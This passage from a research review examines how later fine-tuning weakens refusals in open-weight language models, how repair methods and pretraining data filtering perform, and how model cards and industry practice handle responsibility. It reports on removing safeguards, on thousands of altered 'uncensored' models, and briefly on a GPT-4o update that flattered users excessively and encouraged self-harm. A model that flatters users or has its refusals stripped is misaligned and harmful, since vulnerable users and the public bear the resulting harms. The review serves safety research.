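| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the collapse. The team trained one version of Llama on 10,000 additional refusal examples, which brought its rate down to zero, but training it on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6 percent.

Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, but Llama's exam score fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it was 28, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. A company that tested its product at all probably wouldn't ship that model. The LoRA results look more like competent customisation and are less alarming, except for Llama, which after 5,000 examples answered 44.8 percent of harmful requests while still doing nearly as well as before on the exam.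 Its developer would have a working product and no obvious sign of a problem.

Other experiments differ on which models are fragile. *DataShield* (2026) reports no obvious drop in safety when Llama 3 trains on Alpaca, but a severe one for Qwen2.5. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. After training on 100 school maths problems, Qwen3 1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.42. Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA its score didn't rise. These are all small models, and the size of the effect may be different in one with hundreds of billions of parameters. But a developer can't tell how much safety a model has lost from how harmless the training data is or how good the original model's reputation was.

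### Why harmless training reaches the refusals

It is surprising that training on maths problems affects refusals, because only a few of the possible ways of changing a model's billions of weights seem to matter much for refusing. Each change can be thought of as a step in a space with one dimension per weight. Springer and colleagues show that random training steps would almost always miss the directions to which refusals are sensitive. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random step would on average have one millionth of its squared length in those directions.

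Training steps aren't random, though, and each one changes the starting point for the next. The first steps may improve the model's maths without affecting its refusals. After those steps, the direction that improves maths fastest may be slightly different, and training can start to move the model along the directions that refusals depend on. Springer and colleagues call this "curvature coupling".

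A toy model with two weights shows how the drift builds up. Suppose x controls skill at maths and y controls refusals. Both start at zero, and moving y either way weakens the refusals. Let the training error be −x − k·x·y, where k sets how strongly the two weights interact. At the start x is zero, so changing y does nothing for the error and training moves only x. Once x has grown, moving y also reduces the error, so training starts to push y as well. Early on, after training time t:

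- x ≈ t
- y ≈ k·t²/2
- damage to refusals ≈ λ·y²/2 = λ·k²·t⁴/8

Here λ sets how sensitive the refusals are to y. Doubling the training time makes y four times as large and the damage sixteen times as large. A developer who checks the refusals after a short trial run could find hardly any change and then lose most of the refusals in the full run.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage in a full-size model also grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold. Refusals must depend on a few sensitive directions, the first training steps must move the model very little along those directions, and the coupling must be strong enough. Some existing defences identify the sensitive directions once, before training, and block movement along them. The theory suggests that this protection wears off because the directions shift as the model changes, so a defence would have to keep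 recalculating them.

The paper describes the loss of safety as inevitable under these conditions, but its experiments test only part of the theory. They confirm that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. When training changed all the weights, how far each round moved them along those directions generally matched how harmful the model became, but this didn't hold with LoRA. The team didn't measure the coupling, which takes too much computing, or check the fourth-power growth. The theory is a plausible account of how safety can drift, but developers can't yet use it to predict how much safety a particular product will lose.

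Guo and colleagues explain the same failure as a problem of routing. A model learns to represent harmful subjects during pretraining. Safety training then connects those representations to a refusal, and later training disturbs the connection without erasing what the model has learned. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals became 11.2 times more sensitive to changes in part of the model's last layer, while answers to a science quiz became 1.2 times more sensitive. The team also estimated at each layer whether the model was heading towards refusing or complying. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing remained, but the signal for complying had become stronger.

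In another test, they copied the original model's last-layer activity into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word. Copying it would therefore restore most of the refusal wherever in the model the damage began.

The two teams agree that refusals depend on a small part of a model's weight space, but they describe that part differently. In the Springer theory, the safety-trained model is already highly sensitive to weight changes in certain directions, so small changes there do a lot of damage. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals roughly a hundred times less sensitive across most layers, and that the sensitivity returned near the output only after further training. Nobody has yet reconciled the two accounts, which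 suggest different places to put a defence.

Both accounts suggest that a few unusual examples in the data don't do all the harm. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, it still answered 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent for a random selection. A second selection method helped less, and it made things worse for one version of the model. Screening the training data is therefore worth doing, but a developer can't rely on it alone.

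### Repairing a customised model

If later training mostly disturbs a connection, repair should be easy, and in these small models it is. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 after the 5,000-example run. The developer needs only its own model and a short list of refusals, without upstream help. But a model that refused everything would also score zero on this test, so the result doesn't show that the repaired model is still useful.

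Two methods published in November 2026 repair a customised model without training. Both start from the original safety-trained model, compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and identify the pattern that goes with refusing. They then slightly edit the customised model's weights to strengthen that pattern.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their version, SPECTRA, on five public models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B or Gemma 2 9B and specialised in medicine, law or finance. Before any repair, four of the five still refused at least 99 percent of plainly harmful general requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. The models handled harmful requests in their own fields less safely. The medical version of Llama refused every harmful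 general request but answered 28.8 percent of harmful medical ones, which SPECTRA reduced to 11.6 percent. The finance version of Gemma did worst, answering 71.8 percent of harmful financial requests before the repair and 7.0 percent after it.

SPECTRA also made most of the models harder to jailbreak, though the finance version of Llama didn't improve at all against two of the attacks. The models usually lost little skill. Scores on medical exams didn't change, and false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points at most. The finance version of Gemma, which gained the most safety, also lost the most ability, including five points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The team had to choose the strength of the edit separately for each model.

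In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested their repair on a wider range of models from Hugging Face. For each family of models, they calculated one patch from the original model and applied it to every customised version. This took a minute or two on a single graphics card for the small families. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on 15 public benchmarks grouped into four areas, with higher scores better on every benchmark.

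| Area | Llama 3.2 1B: original | Eight customised versions | With patch | Qwen3.5 27B: original | Four customised versions | With patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |
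| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.5 |

The patch made the small Llama models better at refusing harmful requests than the original was, but it didn't restore the knowledge they had lost in customisation. It made the larger Qwen models safer, but they refused many more harmless requests and their average score fell slightly. The average score also fell for three of the small Llama models.

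These scores are rough because the three AI models that judged the replies all agreed on only 22.4 percent of them. Relying on one judge instead of the majority could reverse the finding that the patch improved safety. The original drop in safety is also hard to interpret, because the eight "customised versions" of Llama include Meta's raw base and some versions that their makers deliberately made unsafe. Leaving out the raw base reduces the average loss from 4.9 points to about 3.1.

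The four customised versions of Qwen3 1.7B were on average slightly better than the original at refusing harmful requests, but their score for answering harmless ones fell from 46.4 to 26.3. Retraining a public model doesn't always make it more permissive, and sometimes makes it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Both repair methods need the weights of the original safety-trained model as well as those of the customised one. Most open publishers now release only a finished model, so the original weights are often easy to get. A company that did its own post-training on a raw base may have no such original. Customers of a closed product can't use either method because they don't have its weights. A publisher could help everyone who builds on its model by releasing a tested patch, or a small set of refusal examples, along with the weights. In the economic models, this kind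 of work is cheaper when the publisher does it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base

Repairing a model's refusals works when further training has weakened them by accident, because the developer wants them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can only make deliberate removal harder. Refusal training is a weak defence against deliberate removal because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. An upstream developer can instead try to stop the model from learning that knowledge.

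In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biological threats. They filtered related text out of the pretraining data in several stages, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on the rest. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than one percent of the computing used to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents. Even so, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), models trained on filtered data do as well as others on unrelated tasks.

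The filtered models were unusually resistant to later training on the missing subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, reports that they still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. A follow-up study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), gives almost the same figures but describes them as the maximum training needed to undo the filtering. Other methods are much less durable. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences added after pretraining withstand several hundred steps when outside researchers test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering outperforms post-training methods by more than ten times.

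This is the strongest evidence that safety work on an open model can last, but it doesn't prove that filtering would stop a determined person. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Assembling suitable data might be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. Filtering probably hinders people with little skill or patience more than it hinders a well-equipped group.

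Filtering also fails when a model can read the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a document containing that information, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, and it could then answer questions about biological threats quite well. Many products now search the web or a company's files and pass the results to the model, so a downstream developer that adds such a search tool may restore some of the information the upstream developer removed. Researchers don't yet know how far this goes on harder tasks. A person without training in a subject is worse than an expert at finding and using the right papers, and the same may be true of a model.

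According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole scientific or technical field. It has done much less to curb general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, or to limit knowledge of narrower scientific topics. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and OpenAI found that one version had little effect on its gpt-oss models. Computer security is especially hard to filter because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge. Larger models might also need stricter filters if they can learn a subject from fewer examples or work it out from related material.

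The protein study applies the idea to models that learn patterns in protein sequences, which developers usually release openly. The models had 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from their training data made them worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with a bigger effect in larger models, and didn't harm their performance on other proteins. This is encouraging for models with a narrow purpose, where a developer can identify the dangerous data fairly cleanly, but general web text has no such clear boundary between dangerous and safe material.

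The computing needed to run a filter costs little compared with the rest of pretraining. If the same share applied to Olmo 3, filtering would add less than $27,500 to the cost of renting the chips. The larger burdens are likely to be hiring experts to decide what counts as dangerous, losing harmless documents, and the risk that the filter fails. A developer may not discover the failure until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

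Upstream developers do filter their data, but often for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and defers filters for individual harms until future models. Casper and colleagues reviewed the reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found that six mentioned curating data for safety, some of them in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. These omissions don't prove that the developers did nothing, but Casper and colleagues also say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, which fits the economic argument.

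### From test scores to harm in use

Almost all of these experiments measure how often a model refuses a fixed list of requests. Answering a harmful request doesn't necessarily cause harm. The answer may be wrong or no better than a search engine's results, and models of this size often contain little knowledge of dangerous subjects. A bank's customers may also never ask its chatbot for help with a weapon, and if someone does, a filter outside the model may catch the request. The experiments leave out such filters because their subject is the weights.

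The tests can also make a product look safer than it is. SPECTRA's medical model passed a general test and failed one about medicine, and most companies that customise a model do so for a particular field. Single questions are also a poor measure of an agent's safety when it works through a task in many steps, none of which looks harmful by itself.

Researchers would need records of incidents in deployed products, linked to the model and training behind each one, to find out how often lost refusals lead to injuries or crimes. Casper and colleagues explain that such records are scarce for open models because anyone can copy and run the weights, no single company sees how people use them, and a product may result from several rounds of changes by different developers. The reviewers regard it as an open question how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

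There is solid evidence of harm in at least one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material involving children. This evidence comes from actual misuse of deliberately modified models, so it doesn't show how much harm results when a well-meaning company accidentally weakens a language model.

### Who has to do which work

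A downstream developer can rely with some confidence on gaps in a model's knowledge if the upstream developer created them by filtering the training data and nobody later trains the model on the missing subject. The model's refusals are a useful start, but the developer has to test them again after each round of training. The tests should include requests from the product's own field and harmless requests, as well as obviously dangerous ones. The developer also has to decide which documents and search tools the model can use, because upstream filtering doesn't control what the finished product reads. Whoever runs the service has to supply the external safeguards.

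Only the upstream developer can filter the pretraining data. A company that downloads finished weights can't change what the model learned from, and repeating the pretraining would cancel the savings that made an open model attractive. The upstream developer is also best placed to provide a safety-trained original for comparison and training settings that preserve refusals.

In the economic game, an upstream developer has less reason to do safety work if it expects others to destroy part of it. This effect is weaker for refusals, because a downstream developer can recover much of the original work with a few examples or a small edit. But the downstream developer has to know that the model needs repair. The publisher's safety scores describe the model as it was released, and they may no longer be accurate after someone else has trained it.

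## What model documentation and developers say about responsibility

A company that builds on someone else's model usually learns about the model's safety from the model card, a document the publisher posts with the weights that describes the model's origin, performance, limits and risks. Almost every popular open model has a card, but builders often can't tell from it what safety work the publisher did or whether anyone repeated the tests after later training. In interviews, engineers at every point in the chain tend to describe the remaining safety work as someone else's job.

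### What the cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found a model card for 498 (99.6 percent), an explicit licence for 425 (85 percent) and "safety-specific fields" for 376 (75.2 percent). Only 106 (21.2 percent) had an acceptable use policy, which is a developer's list of forbidden uses.

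A model card without an acceptable use policy may still describe some uses as unsuitable, but this is only advice. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a model card isn't an enforceable contract. Whether an acceptable use policy is binding depends largely on the licence.

The 21.2 percent figure also depends on how Chae and colleagues treated Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2 percent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but they left it out because the model cards and licences don't refer to it. Including it would raise the share to 40.4 percent. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is what a builder would learn from the documents that come with the model.

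The figure of 75.2 percent is easier to misread. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words in 12 categories of risk, which they took from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. The figure appears to come from this search, since the paper describes no other way of checking the cards for safety content. Many of the search words are ordinary ones that publishers use for other purposes:

| Risk category | Some of the search words | A harmless sentence that would count |
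| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | weapon, nuclear, capability | "The model has strong coding capabilities." |
| Information security | malware, phishing, availability | "See the table for regional availability." |
| How people and AI work together | anthropomorphize, interact | "You can interact with the model from the command line." |
| Environmental impact | environment, ecosystem | "First create a Python environment." |
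| Obscene or abusive content | abuse, nonconsensual, synthetic | "We trained the model on synthetic data." |

The two most common categories are information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256), but the word "capabilities" counts towards both. Publishers routinely describe what a model can do, so some of these cards may mention neither danger.

The search can also miss real tests because its word list leaves out relevant terms such as "safety." For example, it could miss a card reporting that a model refused 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in red-team testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

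A keyword therefore shows at most that the publisher mentioned a subject. "We have not tested this model for bias" counts as much as a full report of a bias test. To rely on a test, a builder would need to know which version of the weights the publisher tested, what requests it used, who judged the replies and how often the model failed. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often give only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out these details.

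Popular models didn't have more thorough documentation. Chae and colleagues counted the safety words in each model's documentation and found that downloads explained less than one percent of the variation. The publisher mattered more, since documentation for Meta and Google models tended to contain many of these words and documentation for Qwen models few. This suggests that each company follows its own habits.

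The comparison covers only popular models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models across Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and found that only 67 percent had a card. Half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. So the most popular models are more likely to have a card, but within that group the most downloaded ones don't seem to have better cards.

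Chae and colleagues found no tendency for models with better safety documentation to attract more downloads. This is slight evidence that builders don't choose models even partly for their safety documentation, and that publishers therefore gain little from writing it, as the economic models would predict for a free base model. The evidence is weak because keyword counts are a crude measure of documentation, and a careful company may ignore the model card and run its own tests.

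### Hidden heritage

A model can inherit behaviour from another model without sharing its weights. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, to score its answers, or to provide answers for it to imitate. Chae and colleagues found that publishers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way, and they call the result "hidden heritage". Someone who downloads the model can't tell whether its refusals came from its own developer or from another company's system.

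Suppose a bank's assistant declines to help a customer hide income from the tax authorities. The bank built the assistant on a version of an open model that a second company had fine-tuned for finance, using answers written by a closed model. That version's model card names the original open model and repeats its safety scores, but it doesn't mention the closed model or any new safety test.

The refusal could have come from the original developer's safety training, or the second company may have introduced it unintentionally through the closed model's answers, or the bank may have added it in its own training. Nobody at the bank can tell which from the card. They also can't tell whether the safety scores still apply, because the original developer measured them before the second company changed the weights.

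The bank can test whether the assistant refuses, and would need to do so even with a perfect card. Knowing the model's history would still help the bank work out which earlier tests are out of date and whom to ask about a failure. The two repair methods described earlier compare a customised model with its safety-trained original, so the bank would have to identify that original to use them. If the assistant learned to refuse from a closed model's answers, the bank can't download that model's weights. Training on those answers also wouldn't have reproduced any filters that the closed model's operator ran outside the model.

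When a model's origins are hidden, it is also hard to credit or blame the right company. People may praise the original developer for caution that its model learned from a competitor, or blame it for a weakness that another company introduced. A secret alignment layer adds to the difficulty because the finished product may have no public model card describing its later training.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business may not know the risks of an AI system it uses. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' technologies are combined, for example if harmless finance training weakened refusals that had worked well in the original model. In that case, even two companies willing to share everything they knew might have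 nothing to disclose until someone tested the combined product.

### What happens to documentation as models are adapted

A derivative model is an existing model that someone has trained further or otherwise changed. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a derivative with the name of its parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct derivatives, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were compressed copies that need less memory.

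Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives across the site tended to have shorter cards than their parents, with more standard or automatically generated text. Licences also changed, usually from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones, and sometimes in ways that departed from the parent's terms. If the parent's licence listed forbidden uses, people who download the derivative may never see them.

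This is the closest available evidence on whether safety information reaches derivatives, but it measures the length and style of model cards, not their safety content. A short card can be reasonable if the uploader of a compressed copy links to the original card instead of repeating it. A long card can be worse than a short one if the uploader has copied safety scores that no longer describe the model.

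Han and Takahashi, who developed one of the repair methods, read the cards of many small fine-tuned models when choosing which to test. Some cards had safety notes and others had none. The researchers deliberately chose a mixture, so their selection can't show how common each kind is.

A more direct study would take a specific finding from a base model's card, such as its refusal rate for medical requests, and check the cards of the model's derivatives to see whether each developer dropped the figure, copied it or measured it again. Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues did this. Chae and colleagues use the term "documentation decay" for safety disclosures becoming detached from derivative models, but leave ways of tracking it to future work.

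According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7 percent of downloads from the site go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original. For most other downloads, a builder has at most one earlier developer to trace. But the 7 percent figure leaves out further training that companies do privately after downloading a model, and the parent tags don't record models that contributed only answers or scores.

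### Models labelled as having their safeguards removed

Some uploaders openly say that they have weakened a model's safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. For one of those labels alone, WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

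WNYC attributes the growth to newer methods that need much less time and expertise. The tenfold rise is therefore good evidence for the first of the three worries, that people can remove the safety work in open models. Someone who wants a model without it may not need to remove it themselves, because someone else has already uploaded one.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content designed to damage systems or access them without authorisation, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms. A model modified only to remove its refusals doesn't clearly fall under either rule, because its uploader may have wanted it for fiction, research or security testing. Stokel-Walker describes the difficulty as drawing a line between an unrestricted tool and one made expressly for attacks.

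Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Another clause allows the company to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets out no criteria or process for doing so. Users can report a model, which opens a public discussion about it, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

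In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down one altered model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. It left others up, including some advertised for the same purpose, and didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why. The Australian eSafety Commissioner's page *Hugging Face* notes that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but that reports of harmful uploads continue.

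That page also mentions that a partner company scans uploaded models for malicious code. The scan protects downloaders against viruses hidden in the files, but it doesn't test whether the model will help them write a virus, so a model with no safeguards can pass.

People who work on the problem disagree about how much the platform should do. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone adds to the risk. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, objects that an altered model simply answers questions and that its users don't necessarily want to cause harm. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such alterations possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

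### Why a count of uploads doesn't measure harm

The figure of 6,500 is a count of listings, and one altered model can have several. If an uploader offers it in four compressed formats, the site may list it as four models. The Granite family shows how common such copies can be. A search for labels can also undercount, because it misses altered models whose uploaders describe them in different words. Labels also don't guarantee that the alteration worked.

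*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched 8,608 Hugging Face repositories for altered models, so that figure may include repositories without altered models.

The 6,500 labelled models equal only about a third of one percent of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted roughly a year earlier. That small share isn't reassuring by itself, because a single capable model among the 6,500 could serve any number of people, and the rest might hardly matter.

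An upload also doesn't show that anyone used the model, and download counts don't distinguish a security company testing its own network from a criminal attacking someone else's.

Measuring harm would also require estimating what would have happened without the altered model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that open models add beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older tools such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly assessed the marginal risk.

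Open models have become much more capable since then. Stokel-Walker cites an Anthropic test from September 2026 in which a recent open model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. These results make serious misuse more plausible than it was in 2024, but they come from tests, and the number of altered models doesn't measure how many attacks have followed.

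### Whose job engineers think it is

Model cards and upload counts show what publishers did, but not why they left something out. The best-known interview study on that question is *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022). Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. The interviews, most of them about an hour long, followed prepared questions but left room for follow-ups. The two researchers then looked for common themes in the answers.

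Most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed worked on components that others would build into something else. Software engineers value this modularity because they can use a component without understanding how it was built. Widder and Nafus argue that it also encourages engineers to treat possible harms as lying outside their component. The interviewees generally acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it.

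A researcher early in the chain had developed a general procedure for improving machine-learning models. When asked about worrying uses, he mentioned only the general ways people can abuse machine learning, and he didn't think his own work added to them. Another interviewee compared his position to that of a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a machine-translation demonstration from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because his team hadn't built it. He also expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations and deal with it. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said.

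Closer to the customer, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between his engineers and the users. He worried that flaws in the product would damage the company's reputation. He also worried about the company's headset and platform supplier, which he didn't trust and couldn't control. Widder and Nafus conclude that people working closer to the final product can see harms more easily but don't reliably take charge of them.

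The division of labour inside companies had a similar effect. One engineer said his normal week included no time for responsible AI and nobody above him had asked him to work on it. Others described ethics forms whose questions they had neither the knowledge nor the authority to answer. Some managers gave this work to contractors or lower-status staff. Several interviewees said they could know a few customers personally but couldn't keep track of thousands.

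The interviews also contain examples of people taking responsibility, usually when something connected them to the consequences. One company cancelled a contract after news reports about how the customer was using its software. A team that made body-scanning software tried it on themselves and changed the design after testing it with users. Nearly half of the interviewees mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, which gave them a definite task and a reason to do it. These cases suggest that engineers' sense of responsibility can change with their incentives and contact with users.

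One of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed had a company that offered its software both as an open-source release and as a download that required an email address. He preferred the second method because the company could see who its users were. They note that such contact could also help a developer hear about problems. A publisher loses that contact when its model spreads through anonymous downloads and copies.

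### What the interviews add to the economic argument

The economic models predict that a developer may do less safety work if it expects another company to make up for it. Many of the interviewees did expect that, but they rarely described doing less as a way to save money. They talked about lacking the authority, time or knowledge, and Widder and Nafus got the impression that the translation engineer wasn't trying to excuse himself. Safety work can therefore be underfunded even if nobody sets out to take advantage of a partner.

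The real situation could also be worse than the game-theoretic models suggest, because developers may not know what safety work others have done. In the game by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, the downstream developer knows exactly how much safety work the upstream developer has done, and adds to it. The translation engineer only assumed that the next person would understand the risk of bias. If that person assumed the supplier had already dealt with it, neither would do the work. A clear model card could correct that misunderstanding, though it wouldn't give either company more money to spend.

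This evidence is limited because the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most concerned older kinds of AI, such as image recognition. Interviews with 27 people can show that a way of thinking exists in different workplaces, but not how common it is. All but one of the interviewees were men. They also didn't necessarily set safety budgets, and an engineer who thinks safety is someone else's job may work for a company that has assigned it to another department.

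*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026, with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They included police officers, researchers, and people from companies and survivor support groups. Commercial pressure is a less convincing explanation in this field, since the participants shared a strong commitment to preventing exploitation.

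Even so, some ethical concerns never led to changes in the systems. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people's professions and institutions influenced which problems they recognised and which they felt able to act on. Some concerns became part of a system's design, while others were narrowed or put off. The study has an even smaller sample, covers a single field and isn't about open models. But its findings make it less likely that hiring more conscientious people would be enough.

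When each participant can blame someone else, people harmed by a system may have nobody to turn to. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Because there are few shared standards for keeping records, it can be hard even to find the company that can fix the problem. A fault that began with a supplier may also damage the reputation of the company it supplies, which gives that company some reason to ask for better records.

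### Why the division is still unclear

Kapoor and colleagues' account of open models suggests that the engineers who say they can't control later uses are partly right. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take back existing copies, and anyone can ignore its restrictions. People who build on the model can also change how it responds. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a benefit because one company no longer decides for everyone what an AI model may say.

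Casper and colleagues use OpenAI's models to show that a developer can't roll back an open model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

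Before release, the publisher chooses the training data, decides which tests to run, and writes the model card. It may be unable to prevent a stranger from misusing the model, but it can still be responsible for failing to mention that it never tested the model's medical advice. The builder controls the later training and the finished product, but may not know about the missing test.

Hosting companies also have some control. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that these companies could help developers monitor or moderate use, since a company that runs models for customers knows which models it is running. It can't monitor or moderate use by people who run the weights on their own computers. The role of a site that only distributes weights remains unsettled, as the dispute over altered models on Hugging Face shows.

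Since 2024, lawmakers have started to divide some of these duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites European rules that can treat a company as the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system, and that extend product liability to makers of defective software. Over the same period, safeguards have become easier to remove and models more capable, so unclear responsibility can have more serious consequences.

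The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, calls on the companies that adapt, host and deploy a model to set up their own safety governance alongside the original developer's. It says that even with this governance, it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a released open model to cause harm.

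## What companies tested and paid for in practice

Company records show more directly than interviews who does the safety work when one company builds on another's model. The fullest record is for Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026 after extensive further training of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Cursor's technical report gives detailed results on how well Composer 2 writes code, but no test of whether it refuses to write malware. OpenAI did much more safety testing before it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, although its tests did not cover heavy retraining by other companies. There is very little public information about what any of this work cost.

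### The launch of Composer 2

Cursor sells a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. It had relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools, so it had good reason to want its own model. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 at $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post gave the model's coding scores and price but didn't mention Kimi.

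Outsiders identified Composer 2's base model almost at once. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* credits a developer called Fynn, who found an internal name referring to Kimi K2.5 in replies from Cursor's servers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Both accounts may be right. Customers learned where the model came from through outsiders' investigation, and Cursor might have kept the secret longer if it had removed the internal name.

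Cursor then confirmed the discovery. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to fix it for the next model. In a later post on Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 and thanked the team behind it.

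In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and rents out computing to train them. The statement doesn't give the terms, so it isn't clear whether Moonshot earned anything from Composer 2 or had a financial reason to make it safer.

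The one-quarter figure is also rough. eWeek and Particle.news apply it to all the computing for the final model, while The Decoder applies it to pretraining. The share matters because European rules use computing to help decide when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it. But customers can't tell from either version how much of the model's caution came from Moonshot. Since even a short training run can remove most of a small model's refusals, a base model could account for most of the computing but very little of the finished model's safety.

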